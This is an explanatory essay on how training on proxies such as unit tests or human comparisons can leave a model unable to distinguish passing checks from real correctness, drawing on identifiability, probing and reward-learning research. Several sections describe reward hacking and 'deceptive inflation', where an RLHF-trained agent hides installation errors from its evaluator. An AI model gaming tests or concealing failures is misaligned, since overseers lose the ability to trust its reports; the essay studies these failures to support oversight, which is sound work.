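# When Training Erases the Difference Between a Proxy and the Intended Objective

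## Proxies, intended objectives and what it means to lose a distinction

Machine learning adjusts a model using a signal that a computer can calculate, such as a score or a reward. The model's designers usually want something that a computer can't calculate directly, such as a helpful answer or a program that works, so they train the model on a measurable substitute. This substitute is the proxy, and what the designers want is the intended objective. The two agree most of the time, which is why the designers chose the proxy, but they rarely agree every time.

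Much of the research on proxies is about how far a model's behaviour drifts from what its designers want as it gets better at scoring well. Another question is whether, after training on the proxy, the model still contains information that distinguishes the proxy from the intended objective. If it does, an overseer (the person or system that judges, monitors or corrects the model) might be able to find that information and act on it. Otherwise, a failure and a success may look the same at every point where the overseer could check.

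### A coding model and its tests

Developers can train a language model to write computer programs by giving it a task, running its program against a set of automatic tests, and rewarding it when every test passes. Training then makes programs of that kind more likely. In a common variant, which *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) describes, the reward is the fraction of tests that pass. The proxy, T, is 1 when all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. The intended objective, C, is 1 when the program does what the task asks on every input it could meet, and 0 otherwise. Developers like tests because they are easy to run in bulk. But tests, like all other automatic checks, are "proxies for intent, never the intent itself", in the words of *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper from the team that builds Alibaba's Qwen models.

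Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. One natural mistake is to start from zero and replace it whenever a larger number appears. That program works on any list with a positive number in it, but returns 0 instead of −3 for the list −3, −7, −2. If the tests contain only positive numbers, the faulty program passes them all. Tests can also fail a correct program, for example if one checks for an exact error message on an empty list and the task description didn't include that message.

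| | Correct program (C = 1) | Wrong program (C = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests pass (T = 1)** | reward, as intended | reward by mistake (a false positive) |
| **Tests fail (T = 0)** | no reward, by mistake (a false negative) | no reward, as intended |

A distinguishing input is a situation in which passing the tests (T) and being correct (C) differ, so the distinguishing inputs are the false positives and the false negatives. T and C agree in the other two cells.

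Both kinds of mismatch are common in practice. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites an audit of two public collections of coding tasks in which 25 to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) reports false negatives in a widely used set of software problems. OpenAI audited problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. Bad tests are overrepresented in that sample, since they are one reason models fail.

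The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1972 that testing can reveal bugs but never prove that there are none. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a function with a finite set of possible inputs is an exception, because someone can test them all. T and C then coincide, and no distinguishing inputs exist. Most useful programs accept far too many inputs to test every one.

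Let x stand for a task together with a candidate program. A language model processes the code it has already written as part of its input, so it does receive x. T and C are then both facts about x, provided that the task description settles what counts as correct. Sometimes it doesn't, because the real intent behind a coding task may depend on offline discussions or a project's unwritten conventions, as *The Verification Horizon* notes. In that case, the information is missing from x before the model computes anything.

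### Where the difference can disappear

The difference between T and C can be lost in three places: the feedback, the model's representation, and the overseer's reading of that representation.

The feedback contains only T. If every correct program in training passes the tests and every wrong one fails, the rewards fit "pass the tests" and "be correct" equally well. But if the faulty list program comes up, it earns a reward, and the data then favour the proxy. Collecting more data of the same kind does not fix this. Random errors in a reward average out over many attempts, but a wrong program that passes a weak set of tests will pass it every time, which is why Zhang treats such errors separately from noise.

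Statisticians have a word for what is missing here. A quantity is identifiable if the available data would fix it uniquely, even in unlimited amounts. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, write S for a possible state of the world, λ(S) for what an observer sees in that state and θ(S) for what the observer wants to learn. Then θ is identifiable when

λ(S) = λ(S′) implies θ(S) = θ(S′).

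This means that two worlds that look the same must also agree on the quantity of interest. Someone who learns only that two numbers add up to ten cannot work out the numbers, however often they hear the total. In the coding example, the reward tracks passing in one world and correctness in the other. The two worlds look the same unless the data contain an input that distinguishes them.

The representation h(x) is a long list of numbers that the model computes internally from its input x. Another part of the model, the head c, turns h(x) into an output, so the whole model is c(h(x)). The faulty list program and a correct one receive the same reward, so the reward does not train h to represent them differently.

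An overseer may look at the model's outputs or inspect h(x) with some instrument. The difference can also be lost at this stage, because the instrument may fail to detect it even when it is present in h(x).

### Measuring what a representation keeps

Information theory makes "keeps" and "loses" precise. The entropy of a quantity Y measures how uncertain its value is:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where the sum runs over the possible values y and p(y) is the probability of each. The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes nine times in ten has about 0.47.

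Mutual information measures how much of that uncertainty goes away, on average, when one learns something else:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

Here H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Mutual information is zero when X and Y are independent, and it equals H(Y) when X determines Y.

It would be natural to say that a representation has lost the intended objective when I(C; h(X)) is zero. That is too strict a test. Passing the tests is good evidence of being correct, so a representation that records only T already has plenty of mutual information with C. What matters is whether h(X) adds anything about C once T is known:

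I(C; h(X) | T) = H(C | T) − H(C | T, h(X)).

If this is zero while H(C | T) is above zero, the representation has lost the distinction. The loss can also be partial. For example, h(x) might separate some faulty programs from correct ones but not others.

A summary of data is sufficient if it keeps all the information in the data about the quantity being estimated. The statistician Ronald Fisher introduced the idea around 1920. If someone tosses a bent coin a hundred times to estimate how often it lands heads, the number of heads is a sufficient statistic, because the order of the tosses adds no information about the coin. The full list of tosses is also sufficient, but it includes the order unnecessarily. A minimal sufficient statistic can be calculated from every other sufficient statistic, so it contains no unnecessary detail.

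Fisher's version concerns an unknown parameter, such as the coin's bias. Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, carries the idea over to trained models by taking the relation between inputs and answers as given and asking what a representation must retain for some head to produce the best answer. In terms of mutual information, a representation is sufficient for predicting Y when

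I(Y; h(X)) = I(Y; X),

and it is minimal when, among all the sufficient representations, it has the smallest I(X; h(X)). Sufficiency is always relative to a target. A representation that is sufficient for T may keep C as well, but it doesn't have to, and a minimal one has no room for anything beyond T.

### What later steps can and cannot do

The data processing inequality covers everything that happens after h(x). If r is any further quantity that a person or a machine computes from h(X) alone, then

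I(C; r) ≤ I(C; h(X)) ≤ I(C; X).

A later step cannot restore information about the input that an earlier step removed. If the faulty list program and a correct one produce exactly the same h(x), then anything computed from h(x) is also the same for both, including the model's output and the reading on any instrument that an overseer attaches. *Before the Choice* (2026) observes that a deterministic model's internal states only reorganise information already present in the full input.

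The inequality applies only to steps that have no access to x except through h(x). An overseer who runs the list program on negative numbers is using x itself, so h(x) does not limit what that test can reveal. Similarly, when someone asks the model a new question about the same program, the model computes a new representation, which may keep information that the old one dropped.

Mutual information also ignores how much computation is needed to extract the information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted, encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt them, but a reader who cannot break the cipher learns almost nothing from them. The paper therefore defines usable information, which counts only what a given class of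 computationally limited readers can extract. Decryption creates usable information, although it cannot create mutual information.

### Absent, suppressed and unused distinctions

With these tools one can separate three conditions that are easy to run together under the word "lost".

A distinction is absent when the representation does not contain it at all. For T and C, this means that I(C; h(X) | T) is zero, so no reader of h(x), however powerful, can recover the distinction.

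A distinction is suppressed when it is still in h(x) but training has made it harder to read. The encrypted message is the extreme case. In a milder case, any simple classifier could read a fact from h(x) before training, but afterwards this would take a more complex classifier or many more examples.

A distinction is unused when it can be read from h(x) but does not affect the output. Such a distinction is easy to construct in theory. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, appends a coordinate to a representation and has the head ignore it, so every output stays the same.

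### What a probe can show

Researchers usually tell these conditions apart with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to test whether some fact can be read from them. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general method. In the coding example, the overseer would first collect programs and establish which are correct, by hand or with a far larger set of tests. (For one standard collection of short Python tasks, Zhang uses an extended set with about a hundred tests per task, compared with three in the original.) The overseer would then run each program through the coding model without further training, record h(x), and fit a classifier that predicts C from h(x). Most probes are linear, meaning they take a weighted sum of the activations. The sample should include only programs that passed the original tests, since otherwise the probe could score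 well just by predicting T.

A high score on fresh examples is evidence that the distinction is present, but it is weaker evidence when the probe is powerful, because such a probe can memorise its training examples. One control that Belinkov reviews is to train the same probe on random labels and measure how much of its accuracy remains. A powerful probe may also compute the distinction itself. If h(x) preserves the full text of the program, a strong enough classifier could analyse the code and find the bug, even though the coding model never did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the insides of neural networks, distinguishes between properties that a probe can compute from a representation and properties that the representation meaningfully encodes.

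A low score is harder to interpret. The distinction may be absent, it may be suppressed (present, but this probe is too weak or has seen too few examples to find it), or the fitting procedure may have failed. If a linear probe fails where a more flexible one succeeds, that suggests suppression, though the caution above about flexible probes still applies. No number of failed probes proves that the distinction is absent, and the review lists inferring absence this way as an improper use of the method.

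A probe also does not show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on data in which every main verb was in the past tense. Tense could not help with that task, yet probes still recovered it from the models' representations about as well as after ordinary training. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers have to intervene, for example by erasing from h(x) the direction that the probe relies on and checking whether the output changes. If the output changes, and the erasure damaged nothing else, the model was using the information. If it does not change, the test is inconclusive, because the model may hold the same information in a second form that the erasure missed.

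An overseer's options depend on whether the distinction is absent, suppressed or unused. If it is absent, the model cannot report it, and neither questioning the model more closely about its internal state nor using a better probe will help; someone has to examine the program itself or change the training. If it is suppressed, a better instrument may be enough. An unused distinction is the most favourable case for an overseer with access to h(x), who can read from it that the list program is faulty even though the model submits it. An overseer who can only ask the model is in a weaker position, because the answer is also an output and may not reflect the distinction, just as the submitted program did not.

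## Which objectives the training feedback cannot tell apart

Training data without a distinguishing input fit "pass the tests" and "be correct" equally well. Most research on which objectives other kinds of feedback cannot tell apart is about reward learning, in which an algorithm infers a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what an agent does, from human behaviour or judgements. Developers then train an agent to earn as much of the inferred reward as possible. They use reward learning for tasks where they can't write down a good reward by hand.

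### Sorting rewards by the data they produce

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) treats a source of training data as a function f that maps the true reward function R to the data R would produce in unlimited supply. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group when f(R₁) = f(R₂), and these groups divide all possible reward functions into the invariance partition of f. A learner that receives only f(R) can find the group that contains R, but it has no basis for choosing among the reward functions in that group.

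How much this matters depends on what the reward is for. Let g(R) be whatever someone wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). The data source suffices for that application when, for all R₁ and R₂,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

This is the definition of identifiability again, with the reward function in the role of the unknown state of the world.

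Suppose the data consist of rewards for ten thousand programs, none of which is a distinguishing input. "Reward passing" and "reward correctness" then lie in the same group. If g is a ranking of those programs, this doesn't matter, because both rewards give the same ranking. But if g is the choice of a program for finding the largest number in a list, the data are insufficient, because "reward passing" permits the faulty program that starts from zero and "reward correctness" rules it out.

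Skalse and colleagues show that if two rewards produce the same data f(R), no further processing of that data can tell them apart, and it may make other rewards indistinguishable too. This is the counterpart of the data processing inequality.

Some ties are harmless. Imagine a coding agent that gains 3 points for finishing a first draft and loses 3 points when it submits the draft. Over the whole task the two cancel, so the agent has no more reason to write one program than another. This is an instance of potential shaping, which changes a reward R into

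R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for an action a, where s is the state before the action and s′ is the state after it. The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state, with zero for states where the task ends. Over a complete run, the amount added on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it, so the total discounted reward changes only by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent can't affect where it starts, so the best policy stays the same, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. Feedback that determines a reward up to potential shaping therefore leaves out nothing that matters for choosing actions.

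### Demonstrations and comparisons

Demonstrations by an expert rule out far fewer reward functions. If the expert always acts optimally, the data show which actions are best but not how much worse the others are. Skalse and colleagues prove that such data narrow the reward down to the functions that make exactly the same actions optimal. That is enough for an agent that will work in the expert's environment.

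Their result assumes that the expert takes every optimal action some of the time. In the coding example, a programmer who submits only correct programs, all of which pass the tests, is acting optimally under both rewards. Under the assumption, an expert who cared only about passing the tests would sometimes submit the faulty list program, so if that program never appears, we can rule out that reward. But real programmers have habits and don't submit every acceptable solution. Without the assumption, flawless demonstrations fit the proxy just as well as the intended objective.

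The other common source of data is comparisons, in which a person looks at two runs of an agent and picks the better one. Write G₁ and G₂ for the returns of the two runs, meaning the total reward that each collects. The standard model of the person's choice is

P(run 2 preferred) = exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)),

where β measures how reliable the person is. When the returns are nearly equal, the choice is close to a coin toss, and it becomes more predictable as the gap grows. The logarithm of the odds works out as β(G₂ − G₁). With unlimited comparisons a learner knows the odds exactly, and if it also knows β, it can calculate the difference in return between any two runs. The feedback therefore fixes the return of every run up to one constant that they all share, and adding a constant to every return does not change which policy is best.

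The person's mistakes make this possible, because someone who never makes mistakes would reveal only the order of the runs. Suppose three outcomes have returns of 0, 1 and 10. Such a person would rank them exactly as if the returns were 0, 9 and 10. But an agent choosing between the middle outcome and an even gamble on the other two, worth 5 on average, should gamble in the first case and not in the second. Skalse and colleagues caution that the advantage depends on mistakes that follow this particular formula, because many other kinds of noise reveal nothing about the size of the gap between returns.

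In practice nobody knows the right formula. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that a full account of how human preferences relate to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science, so every usable model of that relationship will be partly wrong. They also describe Armstrong and Mindermann's result that an algorithm which learns the model of behaviour together with the reward, and prefers whichever pair is simplest overall, will always have degenerate solutions available. These solutions fit the behaviour without capturing what the person wants.

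Real feedback is also finite, so the results on unlimited data are a best case. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures how much information a proxy reward contains about the true reward by the mutual information between the two. If the designers convey their preferences in a message of n bits, the proxy can contain at most n bits of information about the true reward, however the algorithm uses the message. An n-bit message has only 2ⁿ possible values, so it can sort the designers' possible objectives into at most 2ⁿ groups.

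### Objectives that agree throughout training

Even unlimited comparisons cover only what can happen in training. Skalse and colleagues describe this as a mask, meaning that the reward for any step the training environment never reaches can take any value without affecting the data. If the proxy and the intended objective differ only on those steps, the comparisons cannot tell them apart. In the video game CoinRun, the coin lay at the end of every training level, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" earned the same rewards. For a coding model, the equivalent would be training in which every wrong program failed at least one test.

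More data from the same environment will not reveal the situations where the proxy and the intended objective differ. When the agent later meets one of these situations, the reward it has learned for it depends mainly on inductive bias, which is whatever makes the learning procedure prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well.

This can happen even if the new environment contains no unfamiliar places. Suppose that in training an action leads to state A half the time and to state B otherwise. An expert's decision to take the action depends only on the average reward. Rewards of 1 for A and 1 for B have the same average as 11 for A and −9 for B, so demonstrations would be the same under both. If the agent then moves to an environment where the action always leads to B, the action is worth 1 under one reward and −9 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove more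 generally that wherever an action's consequences have changed, the learned reward for it, averaged over the new consequences, could be any number. The proof requires the reward to depend on where an action leads and not just on the action, as it does for most things people care about. Comparisons between individual runs avoid this particular problem, because the person can see whether a run went to A or to B.

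Combining sources also helps if each separates some rewards that the other leaves tied. Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from several environments, because most of the sources they examined leave similar ties when all the data come from one environment.

### Rewards that are sometimes false

Up to this point the data have been incomplete but true. Test results are worse than that, because a wrong program that passes earns a reward it should not have. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model this situation. Each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, but the agent observes

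R̂(s) = K_s(R(s)),

where K_s is a corruption function that may differ from state to state. In most states K_s might leave the reward alone. One of their examples is a boat-racing game in which an agent found that it could score highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets over and over, while losing every race. On that loop the observed reward is high and the true reward is zero.

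Everitt and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem for this model. They measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent earns than an agent that knew the truth could have earned. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each possible world with a second one in which the true reward is 1 − R(s) and the corruption function undoes this flip before applying K_s. The observed rewards are the same in both worlds, so an agent cannot behave differently in them. But whatever the agent does, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at each step, so if it does well in one, it does badly in the other. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. The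 robot could distrust the shower and bake cakes instead, but as far as it can tell, the reward for cakes may be the false one.

Everitt and colleagues note that the theorem is not surprising, since allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between observed and true reward. It shows that some assumption about the errors is unavoidable. A natural one is that at most q states are corrupt, but this is not enough in ordinary reinforcement learning. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that knows this limit, treats observed rewards only as evidence, and tries to maximise the true reward. They also assume an easy environment, with plenty of high-reward states and no traps. In some cases the agent's regret is still close to the maximum. It settles on the state that looks best on the evidence, and if that state is corrupt, nothing it observes elsewhere will correct the mistake.

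The agent cannot tell a true reward from a corrupt one because it learns the reward of a state only by being in that state. With decoupled feedback, it can also receive information about a state while it is elsewhere, for instance from a supervisor's evaluation. Suppose there are two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts what the agent observes there. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, or 0 and 0 if the second state is corrupt, or 1 and 1 if the first is. In each state, an agent with decoupled feedback receives a report on both. If both reports give 0 for the first state and 1 for the second, the agent can conclude that these are the true rewards, because any other answer would require both states to be corrupt.

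More generally, the agent can learn the true reward of a state if it can observe that reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q different states. In the second case at most q reports are false, so the majority is right.

A rough equivalent in coding would be to judge each program with several independently written sets of tests. If at most one set misjudges a program, a majority vote of three sets will judge it correctly. But if all three sets omit negative numbers, they will all pass the faulty list program. Decoupling has the same limit, because without a bound on the number of corrupt states, an agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one where every state is corrupt in a consistent way. Such a bound is plausible for sensors whose faults depend on the agent's location, but less plausible for human judgement, because a person may misjudge the same situation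 in the same way every time.

### Evaluators who see part of what happened

Many human misjudgements come from missing information. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position.

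*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes such cases under reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training language models on human comparisons. In the paper's model, the agent has access to the full state of its environment, but the evaluator sees only an observation of each run, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what happened. The belief matrix B has a row for each possible log and a column for each possible run, and each entry is the probability that the evaluator assigns to that run after seeing that log. If G lists the true returns of all the runs, then B·G lists the return that the evaluator expects for each log, and the evaluator compares runs using these expected returns.

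Standard RLHF takes no account of B. It treats a judgement about a log as a judgement about the run that produced it, and so it infers the return

G_obs(run) = (B·G)(log of that run).

In other words, each run receives the value that it appears to have. (This form holds when a run always produces the same log.)

Their main example is an agent that installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics cards. The agent can attempt the CUDA installation normally, attempt it with a command that discards error messages, or stop after the driver. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator can't know whether the agent stopped early or hid a failure. Let q be the probability that the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure. The table lists the returns when q is 0.5 and r, the evaluator's extra dislike of hidden failures, is 1 point.

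| What happens after the driver is installed | What the log shows | True return | Return that RLHF infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | success | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails, error visible | error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails, error hidden | nothing about CUDA | −5 | −2 |
| The agent stops | nothing about CUDA | 1 | −2 |

If the installation works half the time, attempting it with errors visible has a true value of 3.5 (the average of 11 and −4). Attempting it with errors hidden has a true value of 3, but RLHF infers 4.5, so the trained agent hides its errors.

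A more suspicious evaluator does not easily prevent this. Hiding failures still looks better to the evaluator as long as q is below 5/(5 + r), which is about 0.83 here. Even an evaluator who is 80% sure that a silent log means a concealed failure will train the agent to conceal failures, because a visible failure looks even worse. Lang and colleagues also trained agents in simulation over a range of values of q and r, and the behaviour switched exactly at this threshold.

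They call this behaviour deceptive inflation. A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if it looks better to the evaluator and increases the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates its runs. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which a policy reduces the evaluator's underestimation but lowers true value in doing so. Suppose the CUDA installation has only a 10% chance of working and q is 0.9. The best policy is to stop after the driver, for a return of 1. But stopping looks like concealment, so RLHF assigns it a value of −4.4, compared with −2.5 for attempting the installation openly. The agent therefore attempts the installation, which will probably fail, to avoid the appearance of concealment.

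Lang and colleagues prove that these two faults cover every case of a certain kind. Let J be the true average return of a policy and J_obs its apparent return. Write E⁺ for the average overestimation and E⁻ for the average underestimation. Then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻.

A policy that is best by J_obs but not by J has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than one that is best by J but not by J_obs, so the left side is larger. The right side must then be larger too, which requires a higher E⁺ (deceptive inflation) or a lower E⁻ (overjustification). *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) restates the point for agents in general, saying that an inferior policy can appear optimal only if an evaluation error favours it by more than its shortfall in true value.

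An agent that simply repeats whatever earned a high reward will meet the definitions. It does not have to intend anything, or even represent the evaluator.

### What remains open when the evaluator's beliefs are known

The problem arises partly because standard RLHF uses the wrong model of the evaluator. If the learning algorithm is given the exact B, it can treat each comparison as a judgement about what the evaluator believed had happened. This removes the systematic error, but it may not be enough to recover the true returns.

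Take a clean run with return G₁ and a hidden failure with return G₂, which leave identical logs. On seeing that log, the evaluator believes in the clean run with probability p and in the hidden failure with probability 1 − p. The evaluator's comparisons then depend on the two returns only through

pG₁ + (1 − p)G₂.

Adding any multiple t of (1 − p, −p) to the pair of returns changes their weighted sum by p·t(1 − p) − (1 − p)·tp, which is zero. The evaluator's comparisons with other runs therefore all stay the same.

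Suppose p is 0.8, the clean run is worth 10 and the hidden failure is worth −20. The log then has an expected return of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the clean run were worth 0 and the hidden failure 20, the expected return would also be 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 20 = 4. Both pairs of returns fit the feedback equally well, but an agent trained on the second would try to cause hidden failures.

Standard RLHF would assign 4 to both runs. If a visible failure is worth 0, it would then rate hiding a failure above showing it. An algorithm given p would not, because it treats 4 as an average. But it has only one equation for two unknowns, so it cannot determine both.

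A second kind of log could make it possible to determine both G₁ and G₂. If the same two runs sometimes produced a slightly different log, from which the evaluator thought the two runs equally likely, comparisons with that log would show that (G₁ + G₂)/2 is −5. Solving for G₁ and G₂ from the two averages gives 10 and −20. The evaluator never needs to be certain which run took place, as long as different logs give the runs different weights.

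The general theorem of Lang and colleagues describes exactly which returns fit the feedback. A candidate G̃ produces the same choice probabilities as the true G if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + k,

where k is a constant and G′ lies in the intersection of two sets, ker B ∩ im Γ. The first set, ker B, contains every change in the returns that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every possible log, like the multiples of (1 − p, −p) above. The second set, im Γ, contains every list of returns that some assignment of rewards to individual states could produce. They call the intersection the ambiguity. When it contains only zero, the feedback determines all the returns up to a constant.

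The second condition can resolve the ambiguity even when two runs look the same. In another of their examples, an agent installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation normally prints nothing, so it leaves the same log as skipping NumPy. The agent can instead choose a verbose log that records the success, though the evaluator dislikes long logs. The learner can calculate the return for skipping NumPy from other runs, because the states in that run also occur elsewhere. It equals the return of a failed NumPy installation after Python, minus that of a failed attempt without Python, plus that of doing nothing. Each of these three runs leaves a distinct log. The learner can then use the average for the silent log to work out the return for a quiet success, which leaves no ambiguity.

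In the small case above, there is no such help if each of the two runs passes through a state that occurs nowhere else. Some ambiguity also remains in the CUDA example. When CUDA installs correctly, the log is the same whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. The feedback determines only the average value of these two kinds of success, so it is consistent with a reward that is much higher for success with error messages switched off. An agent trained on that reward would switch them off every time, even though the algorithm had a perfect model of the evaluator.

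Lang and colleagues tested both examples in simulation, with an artificial evaluator whose beliefs they knew. The table's last column gives the truly best policy.

| Setting | Standard RLHF | RLHF with known beliefs | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, q = 0.5 | hides errors | hides errors | installs openly |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success, q = 0.9 | installs openly | stops after the driver | stops after the driver |
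| NumPy, evaluator 90% confident that silence means success | skips NumPy | installs with the normal log | installs with the normal log |
| NumPy, evaluator 10% confident that silence means success | installs with the verbose log | installs with the normal log | installs with the normal log |

Modelling the beliefs produced the best policy in three of the four settings, and standard RLHF in none. The one failure of belief modelling fits the theory, because the CUDA example is ambiguous. The success in the second row does not follow from the theory, because the same ambiguity exists there, and Lang and colleagues attribute it to luck. The environments are tiny, with eight possible runs in the CUDA example, and the algorithm received the exact choice probabilities. The results show that the theory describes what training does when the theory's assumptions hold, but not how large the effect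 is for a language model with human evaluators.

Nobody will know B exactly either. Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in B causes only a correspondingly small error in the inferred returns. They also construct a case with ambiguity in which, even when the beliefs are known, some returns that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF would.

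### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré replace beliefs about whole runs with beliefs about features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security hole, because a person who reads a log does not form probabilities over every sequence of events that could have produced it. Each run has a true strength for each feature, and the evaluator assigns each feature a believed strength based on what they see. The evaluator's values are represented by one weight per feature, and the return is the weighted sum of the feature strengths.

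In one example, an evaluator judges programs by four features: security holes, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The evaluator sees four programs. Only one has a security hole, and the evaluator misses it, so they believe that none of the programs has one. The feedback therefore does not determine the weight on that feature, and it is consistent with a reward that favours insecure code.

Adding one program in which the evaluator notices a security hole is enough to determine the weight. The evaluator still misses the hole in the other program, but the algorithm has access to what the evaluator believed, so it can apply the correct weight to that program's true features. In general, the ambiguity disappears if every run's true feature list is a weighted sum of feature lists, each of which the evaluator believes for some observation. The evaluator can therefore be wrong about many individual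 cases and still give feedback that identifies the objective.

This is more optimistic than the results on whole runs, but it requires strong assumptions. The algorithm must be given the features the evaluator cares about, the evaluator's beliefs about each observation, and the true features of each run. If that information already included the program's security hole, much of the oversight problem would be solved. Lang and Forré relax the requirement by proving that a different model of the evaluator is sufficient if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model can, and if it has no ambiguity of its own. They propose building such a model from the internal representations of a large pretrained network, in the hope that human concepts are simple combinations of what the network already computes. The proposal is preliminary and has no experiments behind it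 in their paper. Another approach would be to ask the agent what happened out of the evaluator's sight, but training a model to report what it knows is itself a hard problem.

### Ambiguous feedback and the model's representation

All these theorems concern the data, not what a trained model represents. In the model of Lang and colleagues, the agent has access to the full state, including the failure that the evaluator can't see. The agent's input x therefore contains the distinction even when the feedback is ambiguous, but h(x) may or may not keep it.

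In the small case with two identical logs, one model could assign 10 to the clean run and −20 to the hidden failure, while another could assign them 0 and 20. Both models fit the feedback, so the feedback doesn't determine which run to prefer, but each model must represent the two runs differently to give them different values. Standard RLHF, by contrast, leads to a model that assigns 4 to both runs, and such a model doesn't need to distinguish them.

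## What the smallest sufficient representation throws away

For any training task, we can use decision theory to work out which inputs a model can treat as the same without doing worse at that task.

### Grouping inputs by their best output

A loss function scores an output against the true answer Y, and lower scores are better. The best output for an input x is the one with the lowest expected loss given what x reveals about Y. The Bayes quotient puts two inputs in the same group when they have the same best output, so the groups depend on the loss.

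| Loss | Best output for an input | What inputs in the same group share |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-one loss (0 if right, 1 if wrong) | the most probable answer | the most probable answer |
| Squared error | the average answer | the average answer |
| Log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer) | the probability of every answer | all the probabilities |

Sevetlidis proves that when every input has a single best output, a representation h is sufficient for a loss exactly when it preserves that loss's quotient, meaning that h(x) never has the same value for inputs from different groups. If two inputs from different groups shared a value, every head would give them the same output, which could not be best for both. If h keeps the groups separate, a head can work out the group from h(x) and return that group's best output.

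A sufficient representation may also separate inputs within a group. It is minimal when it does not, so that h(x) contains only the group. These statements ignore inputs with zero probability, because such inputs don't affect the average loss.

*Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (Sevetlidis, 2026) compares losses using quotients, which group inputs that have the same best output. For example, two inputs might have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 of a "yes". Under zero-one loss, the best output is "yes" for both, so they share a group. Under log loss, the best outputs are the probabilities themselves, so the inputs are in different groups. Log loss is strictly finer here because its groups subdivide those of zero-one loss.

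A representation that is minimal for one loss is never sufficient for a strictly finer loss, because the finer loss requires at least one distinction within the coarser groups, and a minimal representation contains no such distinction. No head can recover the missing distinction from the representation, whether it is a linear probe or a very large network.

### What the merging costs

For log loss, Sevetlidis gives the exact cost of using h(X) in place of the full input:

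lowest log loss from h(X) − lowest log loss from X = I(Y; X | h(X)).

The best forecast from h(X) is the probability of each answer given h(X), and its average log loss is H(Y | h(X)). The best forecast from the full input has an average log loss of H(Y | X). The difference is the information about Y that X contains and h(X) lacks. If the inputs with probabilities 0.51 and 0.99 are equally common and h merges them, the best forecast for both is 0.75. Its average log loss is 0.81 bits, compared with 0.54 bits for separate forecasts, so merging the inputs loses 0.27 bits of information about Y.

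Sevetlidis checks the formula on artificial data with ten equally common kinds of input. The probability of "yes" is between 0.55 and 0.95 for five of them and between 0.05 and 0.45 for the other five. A representation that records only whether this probability is above one half allows 75% accuracy, the same as the full input. Its log loss is 0.5624 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with 0.5040 for the full input. The gap of 0.0584 nats agrees with the predicted 0.0585. Sevetlidis built the representation by hand, so the result confirms the arithmetic but does not show that training would produce this representation.

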